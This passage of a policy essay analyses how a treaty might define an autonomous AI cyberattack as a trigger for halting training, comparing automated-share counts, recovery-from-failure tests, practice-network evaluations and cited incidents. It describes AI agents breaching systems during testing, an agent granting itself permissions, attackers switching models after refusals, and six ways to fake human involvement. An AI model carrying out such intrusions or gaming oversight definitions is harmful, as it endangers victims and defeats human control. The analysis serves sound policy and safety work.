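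Covering only attacks in which the AI obeyed people would be just as bad. The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill, comes close to this in its reporting duty. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which they cited as an example. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires developers to report a loss of control only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they attacked, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report. The bill's draft dates from three days before Hugging Face's disclosure, which may explain the gap. A treaty that copied the exception would exclude the attack in which people had the least say in choosing the target.

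The words "without humans" should cover both kinds of attack, because both show what a model can do without direction and the victim loses the same data either way.

The two kinds of attack could still call for different responses because they have different causes. An attack that nobody wanted suggests a fault in how the developer trained or contained its model. OpenAI listed changes to both of its main stages of training among its remedies for the breach, so there is a good case for stopping that company's training until it has found and fixed the cause. An attack that a criminal ordered may reveal no fault in training beyond the model's willingness to help. The reason for a halt would then be to prevent the next, stronger model, and that reason applies to every developer.

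A treaty could deal with this by adding a separate clause for attacks that nobody ordered. The clause would set no minimum level of damage and would halt training only at the developer responsible. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, which falls far short of the state laws' thresholds of a billion dollars or dozens of casualties. Under the clause, OpenAI would still have had to stop training, but its competitors could have continued.

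## The automated share: why a percentage depends on what is counted

A drafter could ignore who chose the victim and instead measure how much of the intrusion was automated. If the AI did *a* units of work and people did *h*, the automated share is *a* / (*a* + *h*) and the human share is the rest. The units can be minutes, requests, decisions or anything else countable, and the choice of unit can move the human share of a single campaign from almost nothing to 100 percent.

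For GTG-1002, Anthropic gave Claude's part as a share of tactical work (the disputed 80 to 90 percent) and the operators' part as a share of total effort. If total effort includes choosing targets and building the framework, the two shares need not add up to 100 percent.

### GTG-1002 counted four ways

In Anthropic's first example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The human share of the total time could be anywhere from 0.8 percent (two minutes with four hours, or 2/242) to 14 percent (ten minutes with one hour, or 10/70). In the second example, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes, which gives a range of 1.4 percent (5/365) to 14 percent (20/140). But longer runs probably gave the operator more to read. If the shortest times belong together and so do the longest, the human share is about 3 to 5 percent in both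 examples, well below the 10 to 20 percent Anthropic reported for the whole campaign.

Counting steps brings the human share back up. Anthropic broke the first example into 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, who reviewed the findings and approved the break-in, so the human share was 12.5 percent. In the second example, Claude took nine actions and the operator two, or 18 percent. Both results fall within Anthropic's range of 10 to 20 percent, but this may be a coincidence, since the number of steps depends on how finely the writer divided the work.

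Anthropic did not give the number of requests for each target. If one attack took 5,000 requests and five of them led to a human decision, the human share would be 0.1 percent.

Finally, one can count only the decisions to escalate, such as whether to break in and what to take. According to Anthropic, people made all of these decisions.

| What is counted | People | Claude | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
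| Time, first example | 2–10 minutes | 1–4 hours | 0.8–14 percent |
| Time, second example | 5–20 minutes | 2–6 hours | 1.4–14 percent |
| Steps, first example | 2 | 14 | 12.5 percent |
| Steps, second example | 2 | 9 | 18 percent |
| Requests (invented numbers) | 5 | 4,995 | 0.1 percent |
| Decisions to escalate | All | None | 100 percent |

A clause that halted training at 90 percent automation would be triggered by GTG-1002 if automation were measured by requests, but not if it were measured by steps or by decisions to escalate. If it were measured by time, the result would depend on where the true figures fall within Anthropic's ranges.

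### What each unit captures

Counting steps comes closest to what people usually mean by how much of an attack the AI did. A step is a recognisable piece of the work, such as finding a database or copying it out, and investigators can often reconstruct steps from logs. But steps have no natural size. If Anthropic had written "reviews and approves" as one step, the human share in its first example would have been 7 percent instead of 12.5. A better model can also raise the human share by needing fewer steps. If Claude had needed only seven, the operator's two would have made up 22 percent of the attack, even though he did the same work.

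Requests are the easiest unit for an AI developer to count because its servers record every one. But the number of requests measures how active the model was, which can reflect incompetence as much as autonomy. Two agents might steal the same file while their operators make five decisions each. If one agent makes many mistakes and needs 4,000 requests while the other needs 400, the human share is ten times higher for the second agent, so the less competent agent looks more autonomous.

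Hours measure how much of a person's attention an attack uses, and therefore how many attacks a small group could run at once, but faster models distort them more than any other unit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set two OpenAI models to attack the same simulated company network with no human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median run of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If an operator had spent 20 minutes on each run, his share of the total hours would be 0.8 percent with the older model and 2.1 percent with the newer one. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the newer model's fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would raise his share to 5.9 percent. The attack would seem less automated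 as the AI got faster, even though the operator's role stayed the same.

Hours are hard to measure too. Timestamps show how long an agent worked, but the gap between its question and the operator's answer may include time the operator spent on other things. A drafter would also have to decide whether ten agents working for an hour count as one hour or ten. If the operator worked for ten minutes, the human share is 14 percent on the first count and 1.6 percent on the second. A skilled hacker who watches all night without touching the keyboard could be counted as doing half the work or none of it.

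Counting decisions measures control, and the count doesn't depend on how fast the model runs. Investigators need transcripts to tell which choices could have gone differently and who made them, and they need a rule for what counts as a decision. If the operators made five decisions and Claude made 100 choices about where to try a stolen password, counting Claude's choices as decisions lowers the human share from 100 percent to about 5 percent.

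The fifth candidate is the number of hours a skilled person would have needed for the same work. This measures how much expert labour the AI replaced, and it doesn't change if the model gets faster. Logan Graham's estimate of a ten-person team under one operator for GTG-1002 is roughly in this unit. If all eleven people would have worked the same hours, the human share is one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

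In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute tried to measure skilled hours properly, using a set of short hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then worked out the longest task, measured in expert time, that each model could complete 80 percent of the time with a fixed budget. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released that spring, then exceeded that trend.

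They beat it by more than the tasks could measure. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Few experts have been timed on these long tasks. A real intrusion would have no timings at all, so somebody would have to guess how long a hacker would have taken to do what the AI did. An operator could also deliberately inflate the human share, whichever unit a drafter picks.

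### Tests with a fixed list of steps

A controlled test avoids part of the problem. The evaluator gives the model no help, so *h* is zero. The evaluator also fixes the list of steps before the test starts, so the denominator is the same for every model. The percentage then measures how much of the list a model can finish alone.

The Last Ones is the best-known practice network of this kind from the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), the average score rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, from August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 reached 16. Mythos Preview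 and GPT-5.5 both averaged around 22 at that budget, according to The Decoder, and Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack.

| Practice network | Model | Average steps | Runs finished without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | About 22 | 3 of 10; a later version, 6 of 10 |
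| Cooling Tower (7 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (no list) | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent, but that average doesn't show how much of the remaining 31 percent a person would have had to do. The model finished three of its first ten runs without help, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. How much help it needed in those seven is unknown, because a run that gets stuck at step 18 doesn't test the later steps. The model might have been able to do all of them, in which case a person would have had to supply only one step, or 3 percent of the list.

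GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says this kind of result doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for one step or the ability to keep a long plan going. An evaluator could find out by starting the model just past the step where it stalled and letting it continue.

A list of steps exists only if the designers planted a route through the network. Zero Energy, the network that the two Astra models attacked, had no planted route. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the models found ways in that nobody had deliberately put there. Their one objective was to take administrative control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research. Without a list of steps, the attack can be scored only as a success or a failure, so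 a more realistic test can make the percentage of steps impossible to calculate.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a hard practice network, yet it was one of the two models OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The other model, which was unreleased, may have done the decisive work. Still, failing there is poor evidence that a model can't get into a real company. AISI itself calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

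In other ways these tests were easier than a real attack. The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access, so it leaves out the break-in, which the operators of GTG-1002 had to approve. In Zero Energy, a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to hack their way to. Neither network had a security team. Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but Zorz notes that no human or AI responded to incidents, that one of Windows' defences was off for technical reasons, and that the network had no cloud services or real users. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

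When a test network has no defenders, the attack is easier and there are also fewer steps to count. The attacker doesn't need to hide or regain lost access, so those steps are left off the list. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, found that existing evaluations often overlooked these parts of an attack. A model could complete all 32 steps on a list and still need a person for the steps left out.

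A test without people also can't show how people and an AI would divide a real attack between them. AISI didn't measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker. In testimony to Congress in June, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, asked for more studies of how models change the performance of human operators (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Such studies would at least give a drafter some measured examples of people and AI sharing the work.

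### Whether a percentage could serve as the line

A percentage is simple to state and allows for gradual thresholds. A treaty could require governments to share information when attacks reach 70 percent automation and halt training at 95, which would give everyone some warning. The percentage is also fairly hard to manipulate by adding a pointless confirmation button, since one click in a count of 1,000 steps lowers the automated share by only a tenth of a percentage point.

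But the formula counts every step equally, even though some matter more than others. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 steps of an attack on a bank, and the operator contributes one, by persuading an employee to hand over a password. The attack is 99.9 percent automated, but if the agent had no other way in, it would have failed without the operator. Because the steps of an intrusion depend on each other, the share that an AI can carry out doesn't show whether it could complete the intrusion alone.

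Test scores for separate skills have the same weakness when they are averaged. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, and 52 percent on evading detection. The average is 84 percent, up from 77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evasion score rose only from 51 percent to 52. An attacker who needed a person to keep the intrusion hidden when using Sol would probably still need one with Astra, even though the higher average makes Astra look clearly closer to full automation.

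The obvious fix is to weight each step by its difficulty. Flynn and colleagues offer a basis for this. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified the bottlenecks, the stages where AI could most change the cost of an attack. A drafter might weight each step by the hours a skilled person would need for it, which can change the percentage substantially. Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones covered 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent. Because the later steps were slower, those 22 represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that an expert was then thought to need, or 43 percent.

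Weighting works well if the human does the hard part. Suppose each of the agent's 1,000 steps against the bank would take an expert two minutes, about 33 hours in all, and the operator spends 40 hours finding a previously unknown flaw. The plain count still gives 99.9 percent automation, but the weighted share is 45 percent, which is much closer to the truth. Weighting doesn't help with the password, though. If persuading the employee took ten minutes, the weighted share is 99.5 percent, even though the attack depended entirely on that conversation. Something easy for a person can be impossible for the AI, and AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly.

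Steps could instead be weighted by how often AI models fail at them. That would account for the password, but the weights would go out of date with every new model, and two identical attacks a year apart would get different scores. Weights based on human hours are also unreliable. The estimate for The Last Ones has been 14 hours and 20 hours at different times, for the same 32 steps, and AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is, according to Thesis9. AISI commissioned these networks and can inspect them at leisure, whereas after a real attack, officials would be assigning the weights while the world's AI companies waited to hear whether they had to stop training.

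A capability trigger doesn't need to weight individual steps if it counts whole attacks. A run then fails if the model misses one indispensable step, however many others it completes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies, at the 95 percent confidence level, a success rate of at least 78 percent under the same conditions. The trigger could require a much lower rate. A model that finishes three runs in ten, as Mythos Preview first did on The Last Ones, would get into about nine of 30 similar networks, which may be enough for an attacker.

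An event trigger has to be judged from a single run, and people usually took part in that run. The automated share can help investigators describe what those people did, as long as they say what unit they are counting. To judge whether the AI needed those people, investigators have to look at the moments when a person stepped in and ask what the agent would have done if nobody had.

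## Recovery from failures: what separates autonomy from automation

An attack can run without anyone stepping in and still involve no intelligence. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. Within a day it had infected thousands of machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Morris did not pick those machines or approve any of the copying. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

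After the release, nobody approved any step of either attack or supplied a list of victims, so both were 100 percent automated, measured by steps or by hours. An attack from 1988 would have counted as autonomous under a clause that required only the absence of human involvement after release.

An autonomous-attack trigger that covers only AI excludes these two worms, because neither contained any. It would not exclude a new worm whose author had added a language model to write the ransom notes. That worm would contain AI and spread without humans, even though the AI had nothing to do with the spreading.

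### Foreseen and unforeseen trouble

The usual way to exclude worms is to separate automation from autonomy. An automated system follows steps set in advance, while an autonomous one changes what it does when it meets something nobody foresaw. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, takes this distinction from robotics. A factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times is automated, however precise it is. To be autonomous, it would have to adapt to situations its designers had not programmed it for.

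The Morris worm could deal with some failures. It had several ways into a machine and tried another if one failed. It also checked whether a copy was already running, to avoid infecting the same machine repeatedly. Morris guessed that administrators might fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until the machines were unusable. The worm could not detect the problem or change the rate. NotPetya was just as inflexible. A researcher soon found that a file with a particular name stopped it from running on a machine, and the worm had no way around this.

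A fallback written in advance is therefore still automation. But nobody programs a language model for particular situations, so by Mayoral-Vilches's standard almost anything a model does might count as adaptation. A more useful test is what the operator foresaw. An agent that deals with a blocked connection as the operator's instructions explain is carrying out the operator's plan, but if the instructions don't mention blocked connections and the agent finds its own way round one, the solution is the agent's.

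DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held in August 2016, falls somewhere between a worm and an agent. Seven computer systems had to find flaws in programs they had never seen, repair their own copies and attack their rivals' copies, without human help. Nobody could have scripted the right moves for each program beforehand, so the systems were adapting. But they adapted within narrow limits, because DARPA had built a simplified operating system for the contest and the systems' designers had chosen the methods for finding flaws.

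The winner, Mayhem, malfunctioned partway through, and the rules barred its designers from intervening. It still won because of the lead it had already built. It then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. Mayhem handled unfamiliar programs well but its own malfunction badly, so whether it counts as autonomous depends on which of those abilities the definition requires.

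### Who takes over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5, partly by who takes over when the system can't handle a situation. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, but the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car is also limited to certain conditions, but it brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

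Mayoral-Vilches adapted these levels to hacking tools. His Level 3 systems can carry out a complete attack in a well-defined situation but need a person for unusual cases. He placed the best tools of 2025, including one he helped develop, at Levels 3 and 4, and called Level 5 aspirational.

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) placed 39 of 47 offensive systems at Level 3 in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, which they have since extended to include systems from 2026. Level 3 is the highest of the four levels on their scale, so this result is more notable than the same rating on the six-level scale would be.

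| Level | Mayoral-Vilches | Shahriar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person works with no tools | The system only makes recommendations |
| 1 | A person uses tools and makes every decision | The system assists a human operator |
| 2 | The AI suggests a plan and a person carries it out | The system does parts of the job, and a person approves critical decisions |
| 3 | The AI attacks alone in well-defined situations, and a person handles the exceptions | The system plans and carries out the whole job with little or no human intervention |
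| 4 | The AI handles the whole job in limited settings, with human oversight | – |
| 5 | The AI handles every job in all conditions | – |

Both works give VulnBot as an example of a Level 3 system. Mayoral-Vilches means that VulnBot needs a person when something unexpected happens, while Shahriar and colleagues mean that its designers let it run from start to finish without asking anyone. Both can be right, because Shahriar and colleagues classify the authority a system has, and they state that their levels do not describe the ability of the model inside it. The 39 systems have permission to work alone, but some of them may get stuck every time.

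The survey also suggests that researchers have rarely tested the hardest kinds of recovery. Shahriar and colleagues found 50 papers on systems that exploit flaws, but only 13 on what happens after entry and two on keeping access to a network. They think this is partly because researchers have ethical worries about building such systems, and partly because current models struggle to stay hidden for long.

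The driving comparison is imperfect because a Level 4 car that pulls over has dealt with its failure safely, whereas an agent that stops has failed to break in. Mayoral-Vilches also requires a Level 4 system to fix the flaws it finds, which an attacker has no reason to do. An agent built purely for attack could therefore stay at Level 3 no matter how well it recovered from failures.

A more serious problem is that he treats permission and rescue as the same thing. He places any system that requires a human click at Level 3 at most. That works for a car, which asks the driver to take over because it can't continue, but an attack framework may ask for approval when the agent could have continued without it.

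His main example, a hacking tool called XBOW, shows why this matters. The company behind it called it fully autonomous after it topped the rankings on HackerOne, a site where people report security flaws for rewards. Mayoral-Vilches objects that the company's staff reviewed XBOW's findings before submitting them, and concludes that it needed a human safeguard. But the company said it reviewed the findings to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Mayoral-Vilches does not say how many findings the staff rejected, which would show whether XBOW needed the review.

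### Errors and false beliefs

The simplest failure is a tool error, such as a command that times out. The agent usually gets an error message, which often identifies the problem. Even so, agents were unreliable at recovering from these errors until recently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large panel of experts and published that February, found that agents in research settings sometimes failed to recover from simple errors without human help. According to TechInformed, it concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans.

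That conclusion is now out of date, at least for practice networks. By December, OpenAI's newest models were completing a whole simulated attack without help in every run, which they could not have done if simple errors still stopped them.

Evidence also comes from a real attack, a credential theft that took under six hours and that Google described in September 2026. CyberInsider reports that the attack's agents resolved errors in real time and switched internet addresses "without requiring continuous human input", wording that allows for occasional human help.

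It is harder to tell how much of this was adaptation. The attacker had given the agents written playbooks, and switching addresses sounds like something a playbook would cover. If the playbooks also listed common errors and their solutions, the agents were partly doing what the Morris worm did when one way in failed and it tried the next. The attacker couldn't have foreseen much in six hours, which suggests that the agents worked out some of the solutions themselves, though the attacker may have written the playbooks for an earlier job.

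A false belief about progress is harder to recover from because no error message appears, and the agent continues as though a step had worked. The invented findings that Anthropic reported in GTG-1002 were errors of this kind. A failed login could reveal that a password was false, but no system would have rejected public information that Claude presented as a discovery, so the operators were harder to replace in those cases.

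Agents can sometimes catch their own mistakes. Unit 42 recovered the log of a session from 7 May 2026 in which a Chinese-speaking hacker's DeepSeek agent initially identified a system as vulnerable. The agent then reread the attack code it had downloaded, found that the system did not meet one of the code's conditions, and looked elsewhere.

But the same agent made a much worse mistake without noticing. When the hacker sent it a command over Telegram, it shared files from his home directory instead of an isolated folder, and as far as the agent could tell, the command had worked. Anyone on the internet could then read his target lists, keys and logs, which is how Unit 42 came to study them.

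Agents lose track of what they have already done, another weakness that the International AI Safety Report listed. Shahriar and colleagues describe several systems that compensate by storing the state of an attack in a separate task list or graph, so the model doesn't have to remember it. GTG-1002's framework did something similar, which let a campaign resume days later without anyone reconstructing its progress. People still solved the problem, but they did it once, before the attack, so no one had to step in when the agent forgot something.

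### Dead ends

At a dead end, the agent has detected that its approach failed and has to find another. The 7 May session contains two dead ends, and the hacker seems to have done very little in either. The agent first looked for systems running one program and found 84. Only one was vulnerable, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent wrote that the number of exploitable systems was "probably 0" and that it should look for flaws that affected more machines.

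It then compared ten families of software and chose one with more than 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of those installations and found three running vulnerable versions. All three turned out to be protected. It next tried more than 50 others, which were also protected, and the log ends there.

Unit 42 could not recover any instruction from the hacker after the first one. He may have sent others, but in the log each change of plan follows from the agent's own reasoning. No worm could change its plans this way. The agent still did not break into anything, whereas the hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. He used different flaws, so his success doesn't show that he could have made the agent's attacks succeed.

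Whether the agent recovered at all is also debatable, since it dropped each intrusion and looked for an easier victim instead of reviving the original attack. That was sensible for an opportunist, but an intelligence service that wants one ministry's files can't switch to another ministry. Its agent would have to find a new way into the same network, and an agent that is good at changing victims might be poor at this.

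Unit 42 told its test system, Zealot, to steal sensitive data from a practice cloud network and gave no further guidance on how to do it. When Zealot was denied access to a database, it gave itself the permission it needed and copied the data out by another route. But Unit 42 had planted the weaknesses that made this possible, so a workable route always existed.

The team also had to step in several times because Zealot got caught in loops. One of its agents kept focusing on machines that a person could see were irrelevant, and it wasted a lot of time and computing power before reaching the same conclusion. The third problem listed in the International AI Safety Report, that agents run irrelevant commands, is much the same behaviour. A human who ends a pointless search contributes judgement, but an operator with plenty of money could let the search run.

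### Defenders and lost accounts

Defenders who discover an intrusion may close the account the agent is using, change the passwords it has stolen or disconnect the machine it came in through. There is little public evidence that AI can recover from such measures without human help. The practice networks that the newest models have beaten had no security staff, and no published account of the Hugging Face breach describes the agents getting back in after the company contained them.

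Attackers seem to be avoiding this problem instead of solving it. Otto reports that automated tools like exploit_agent give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. A noisy attack still works if it finishes before anyone responds. John Hultquist, a Google analyst, told SiliconANGLE that criminals will gravitate to attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". An agent used this way may never have to recover from discovery, so its success does not show whether it can do so.

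The agent can also lose resources it runs on, such as its account with an AI company, its servers and the money that pays for both. The AI account may be the hardest to recover, because the agent cannot run without a model. When Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, Claude could not have opened new ones. A person or a conventional program with spare accounts would have had to restore access.

Attackers can protect against losing access to a model by using more than one. A ban by one company would not have stopped exploit_agent completely, because some of its models ran on the hackers' own machines. The hacker in Unit 42's report also set up several models. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of his requests, and the company disabled an account that it thinks was his. Unit 42 believes such refusals probably led him to rely on DeepSeek. If so, the attack recovered because he switched to another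 company's model.

Hackers have also begun stealing computing power to run AI. SiliconANGLE describes a suspected Chinese group that installed freely available models in its victims' cloud systems, and another attacker who used a leaked access token to start powerful servers at a victim's expense. In principle, an agent could do the same and move itself onto the stolen machines, but SiliconANGLE doesn't describe either case that way, and people appear to have carried out both. The highly autonomous agent that researchers defined in March 2026 would have to replace its own servers and money, and there is no confirmed example of one doing so in a criminal attack.

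### The case for making recovery the test

Recovery separates worms from agents better than the other tests do. It also explains why a small amount of human help can matter so much. Suppose an intrusion faces *n* obstacles and the AI gets past each one alone with probability *r*. If the obstacles are independent, the AI finishes without help with probability *rⁿ*. If a person is always available, the AI needs help *n*(1 − *r*) times on average.

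| Chance of getting past each obstacle alone | Average rescues in 20 obstacles | Chance of finishing with no help |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 2 | 12 percent |
| 98 percent | 0.4 | 67 percent |
| 99.5 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

An operator who rescues the agent twice might work for ten minutes in a day, and he would look unimportant by almost any measure of how much of the work was automated. Yet without him, about seven attacks in eight would fail. That estimate treats obstacles as independent, but an agent that can't solve one kind of problem will probably fail at the next of the same kind. Even allowing for this, most attacks would depend on the operator's help.

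Supporters of the recovery test can also argue that it shows who controls the attack. If an agent stops whenever it gets stuck, the person who restarts it decides each time whether the attack continues, and can end it by doing nothing. Someone whose approvals never change anything has no such power in practice, even if he gives them every hour.

This goes slightly too far, because a person can be needed without being in charge. A hacking group might hire a technician to fix its agents without telling him who the victims are. Recovery measures how much the AI depends on people, rather than who directs it. For a halt on training, dependence is more relevant because it shows how much the AI still cannot do.

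The kind of rescue also matters. A timer could have replaced the criminal who restarted his agent in the freight company example, but it could not replace an operator who explains that the agent has misread a network map. An agent that still fails when a timer restarts it after every stop needs a person, or at least a better program around it.

The software framework around a model can greatly affect its performance. Shahriar and colleagues cite HPTSA, a system in which a planning agent directs several specialists. Its first-attempt success rate fell by a factor of 13 when its designers removed that coordination. A model that can't recover from failures in one framework may recover easily in another, so a capability test should use the best framework available.

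### Attacks in which nothing goes wrong

The main objection to the recovery test is that it only works when an attack meets an obstacle. Unit 42 wrote that its hacker's agent failed narrowly, because victims with weaker default settings would have been open to attack, which is probably true. But if the first victim had had weaker settings, the agent would have broken in at once, and the attack would have been weaker evidence of autonomy because nobody would have learned that the agent could abandon a failed plan and make another.

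Attacks that move fast or hit many targets are less likely to include a recovery from failure. The PaperCut agents broke into organisations within seconds of each other, which left little time for anything to go wrong and be fixed. An operator who attacks a thousand websites can also ignore every failure and keep whatever succeeds. A system like exploit_agent loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, and if it just moves to the next site, it may never need to recover from anything.

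A clause that required proof that the AI recovered from failures would miss some very damaging attacks. A future NotPetya, written by an AI and released without further help, could cost billions of dollars without ever adapting. A drafter who mainly wants to prevent damage would find that gap unacceptable. But the original NotPetya did its damage without any AI, so damage alone is weak evidence of how capable models have become or whether stopping their training would help.

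Capability triggers can avoid the problem, because an evaluator doesn't have to wait for something to go wrong. She can break one of the agent's tools, plant a worthless file marked "secret", or change a stolen password halfway through a run. She can also have a security team remove the agent from the network, or cut off one of its servers. If she does each of these in ten runs, she learns which failures the agent can handle and how often. Some would be expensive to stage, particularly the one with the security team, but the least is known about those.

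For an event trigger, the best substitute would be a similar test after the attack. Investigators who have the attacker's software could run it on a practice network, with the same model, and introduce failures that did not occur in the real attack. The result would show what the agent could have done without its operator, but not what the operator did during the attack.

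## How operators could stay under the line, and what evidence would show it

A criminal gang has little reason to care whether its attack counts as autonomous, because a halt on training would leave it with the models it already uses, and adding a confirmation button would slow its attack. An intelligence service has more reason to care, particularly if the halt would stop developers in its own country. Some of the people with the strongest motives had no part in the attack.

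The developer of the attacker's model could lose billions of dollars in a halt, and it often holds the best records of what the operator typed. It could also design its products with the clause in mind. If its coding agent always required the user to click to approve entry to a new system, every break-in that used the agent would include a human approval.

A government that doesn't want a halt is in a similar position. Its investigators may decide whether a human was in charge, and the operator may be its own intelligence service.

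### Reasons to overstate autonomy

Other people, such as security companies that sell protection against autonomous attacks, would gain from a false alarm. Google published two pages about exploit_agent on the same day. The research report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), has the fairly cautious subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes Google's AI defence product, made the bolder announcement that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. If a trigger existed, Google would have a reason to be more cautious, because it trains frontier models and would have to stop training them.

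A developer or government that is behind in AI might want a halt to keep its rivals from getting further ahead, and someone who believes AI development is too dangerous to continue might want one too. Any of them could stage an attack using a rival's model.

If people who want to cause a halt set an agent loose and give it no further direction, the attack is still autonomous. It is as much evidence about the model as a criminal's attack would be, so a drafter has little reason to exempt it. The halt would be falsely triggered only if people secretly steered the agent and then destroyed the evidence.

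### Six ways to add a human

An operator, or someone covering for one, could make an attack look more human in at least six ways.

| Move | Example | Test it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Token approvals | A person clicks "yes" at each checkpoint without reading the request | Approval checkpoints |
| Approval in advance | A person signs a plan that permits every later break-in | Approval checkpoints |
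| A signed target list | An AI compiles 50,000 addresses and a person approves the file | Target selection |
| Trivial manual steps | A person pastes in commands the AI wrote, or pauses the agent and then "rescues" it | Automated share and recovery |
| Splitting the work | One person reads the reports and another clicks | Approval checkpoints and automated share |
| Decisions claimed afterwards | The operator says he told the agent to change course | All four |

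An operator who approves a break-in in advance can keep it from counting as autonomous if the test is whether a person authorised it, but not if the test is whether the agent had to stop and wait.

Signing a long list is easy because nobody has to read it. Burr & Forman, a law firm, describes a marketing campaign in which GoDaddy sent one text message to nearly 100,000 customers from a list GoDaddy had supplied. Reading a list of 100,000 at one phone number per second would take about 28 hours.

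An AI can also choose targets one at a time and leave a person to approve each one. During a breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025, ChatGPT produced thousands of reports "telling the human operator exactly which internal targets to attack next", according to an executive at Gambit Security, which investigated the breach. Security Boulevard quoted the executive in *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. These targets were inside the agencies, so the hacker may still have chosen the agencies himself.

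Operators can use trivial steps to lower the automated share much more easily when it is measured in hours than in requests. If an agent works for nine hours, a person who watches the screen for one hour accounts for 10 percent of the total time. If the agent sends 9,000 requests, a person would have to send 1,000 by hand to reach the same share.

A gang could split the work so that one member reads the agent's reports but can't stop it, while another can stop it but never sees the reports. Neither person is an informed supervisor, though the gang as a whole seems to have one.

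An operator can easily claim afterwards that a person made a particular decision. The claim is hardest to disprove for target selection, because a person can choose a victim without writing anything down.

### People paid to click

American debt collectors spent years using a human click to stay outside a legal definition. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system" unless the person called has consented. Congress defined such a system as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. Although the definition doesn't mention people, the Federal Communications Commission wrote in 2003 that the basic function of such equipment was to dial "without human intervention", as RumbergerKirk's *High Court Weighs In On Auto Dialer Definition Under TCPA* recounts. Many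 judges then treated human intervention as the main question.

LiveVox, which supplied calling software to debt collectors, sold automatic diallers and a system called Human Call Initiator. In the latter, a "clicker agent" clicked a box to launch each call, and a "closer agent" spoke to anyone who answered.

Stellar Recovery, a collection agency, used a calling system named Human Call Initiator to pursue a debt to Dish Network. The number it called belonged to Eduardo Pozo, who said he didn't owe the money. Stellar's call log lists 46 calls in less than eight weeks, although another of its documents shows only 16. Pozo sued, and in *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery Collection Agency* (2016) a federal court in Florida ruled that the system could not be an autodialler because a person had to click to start every call.

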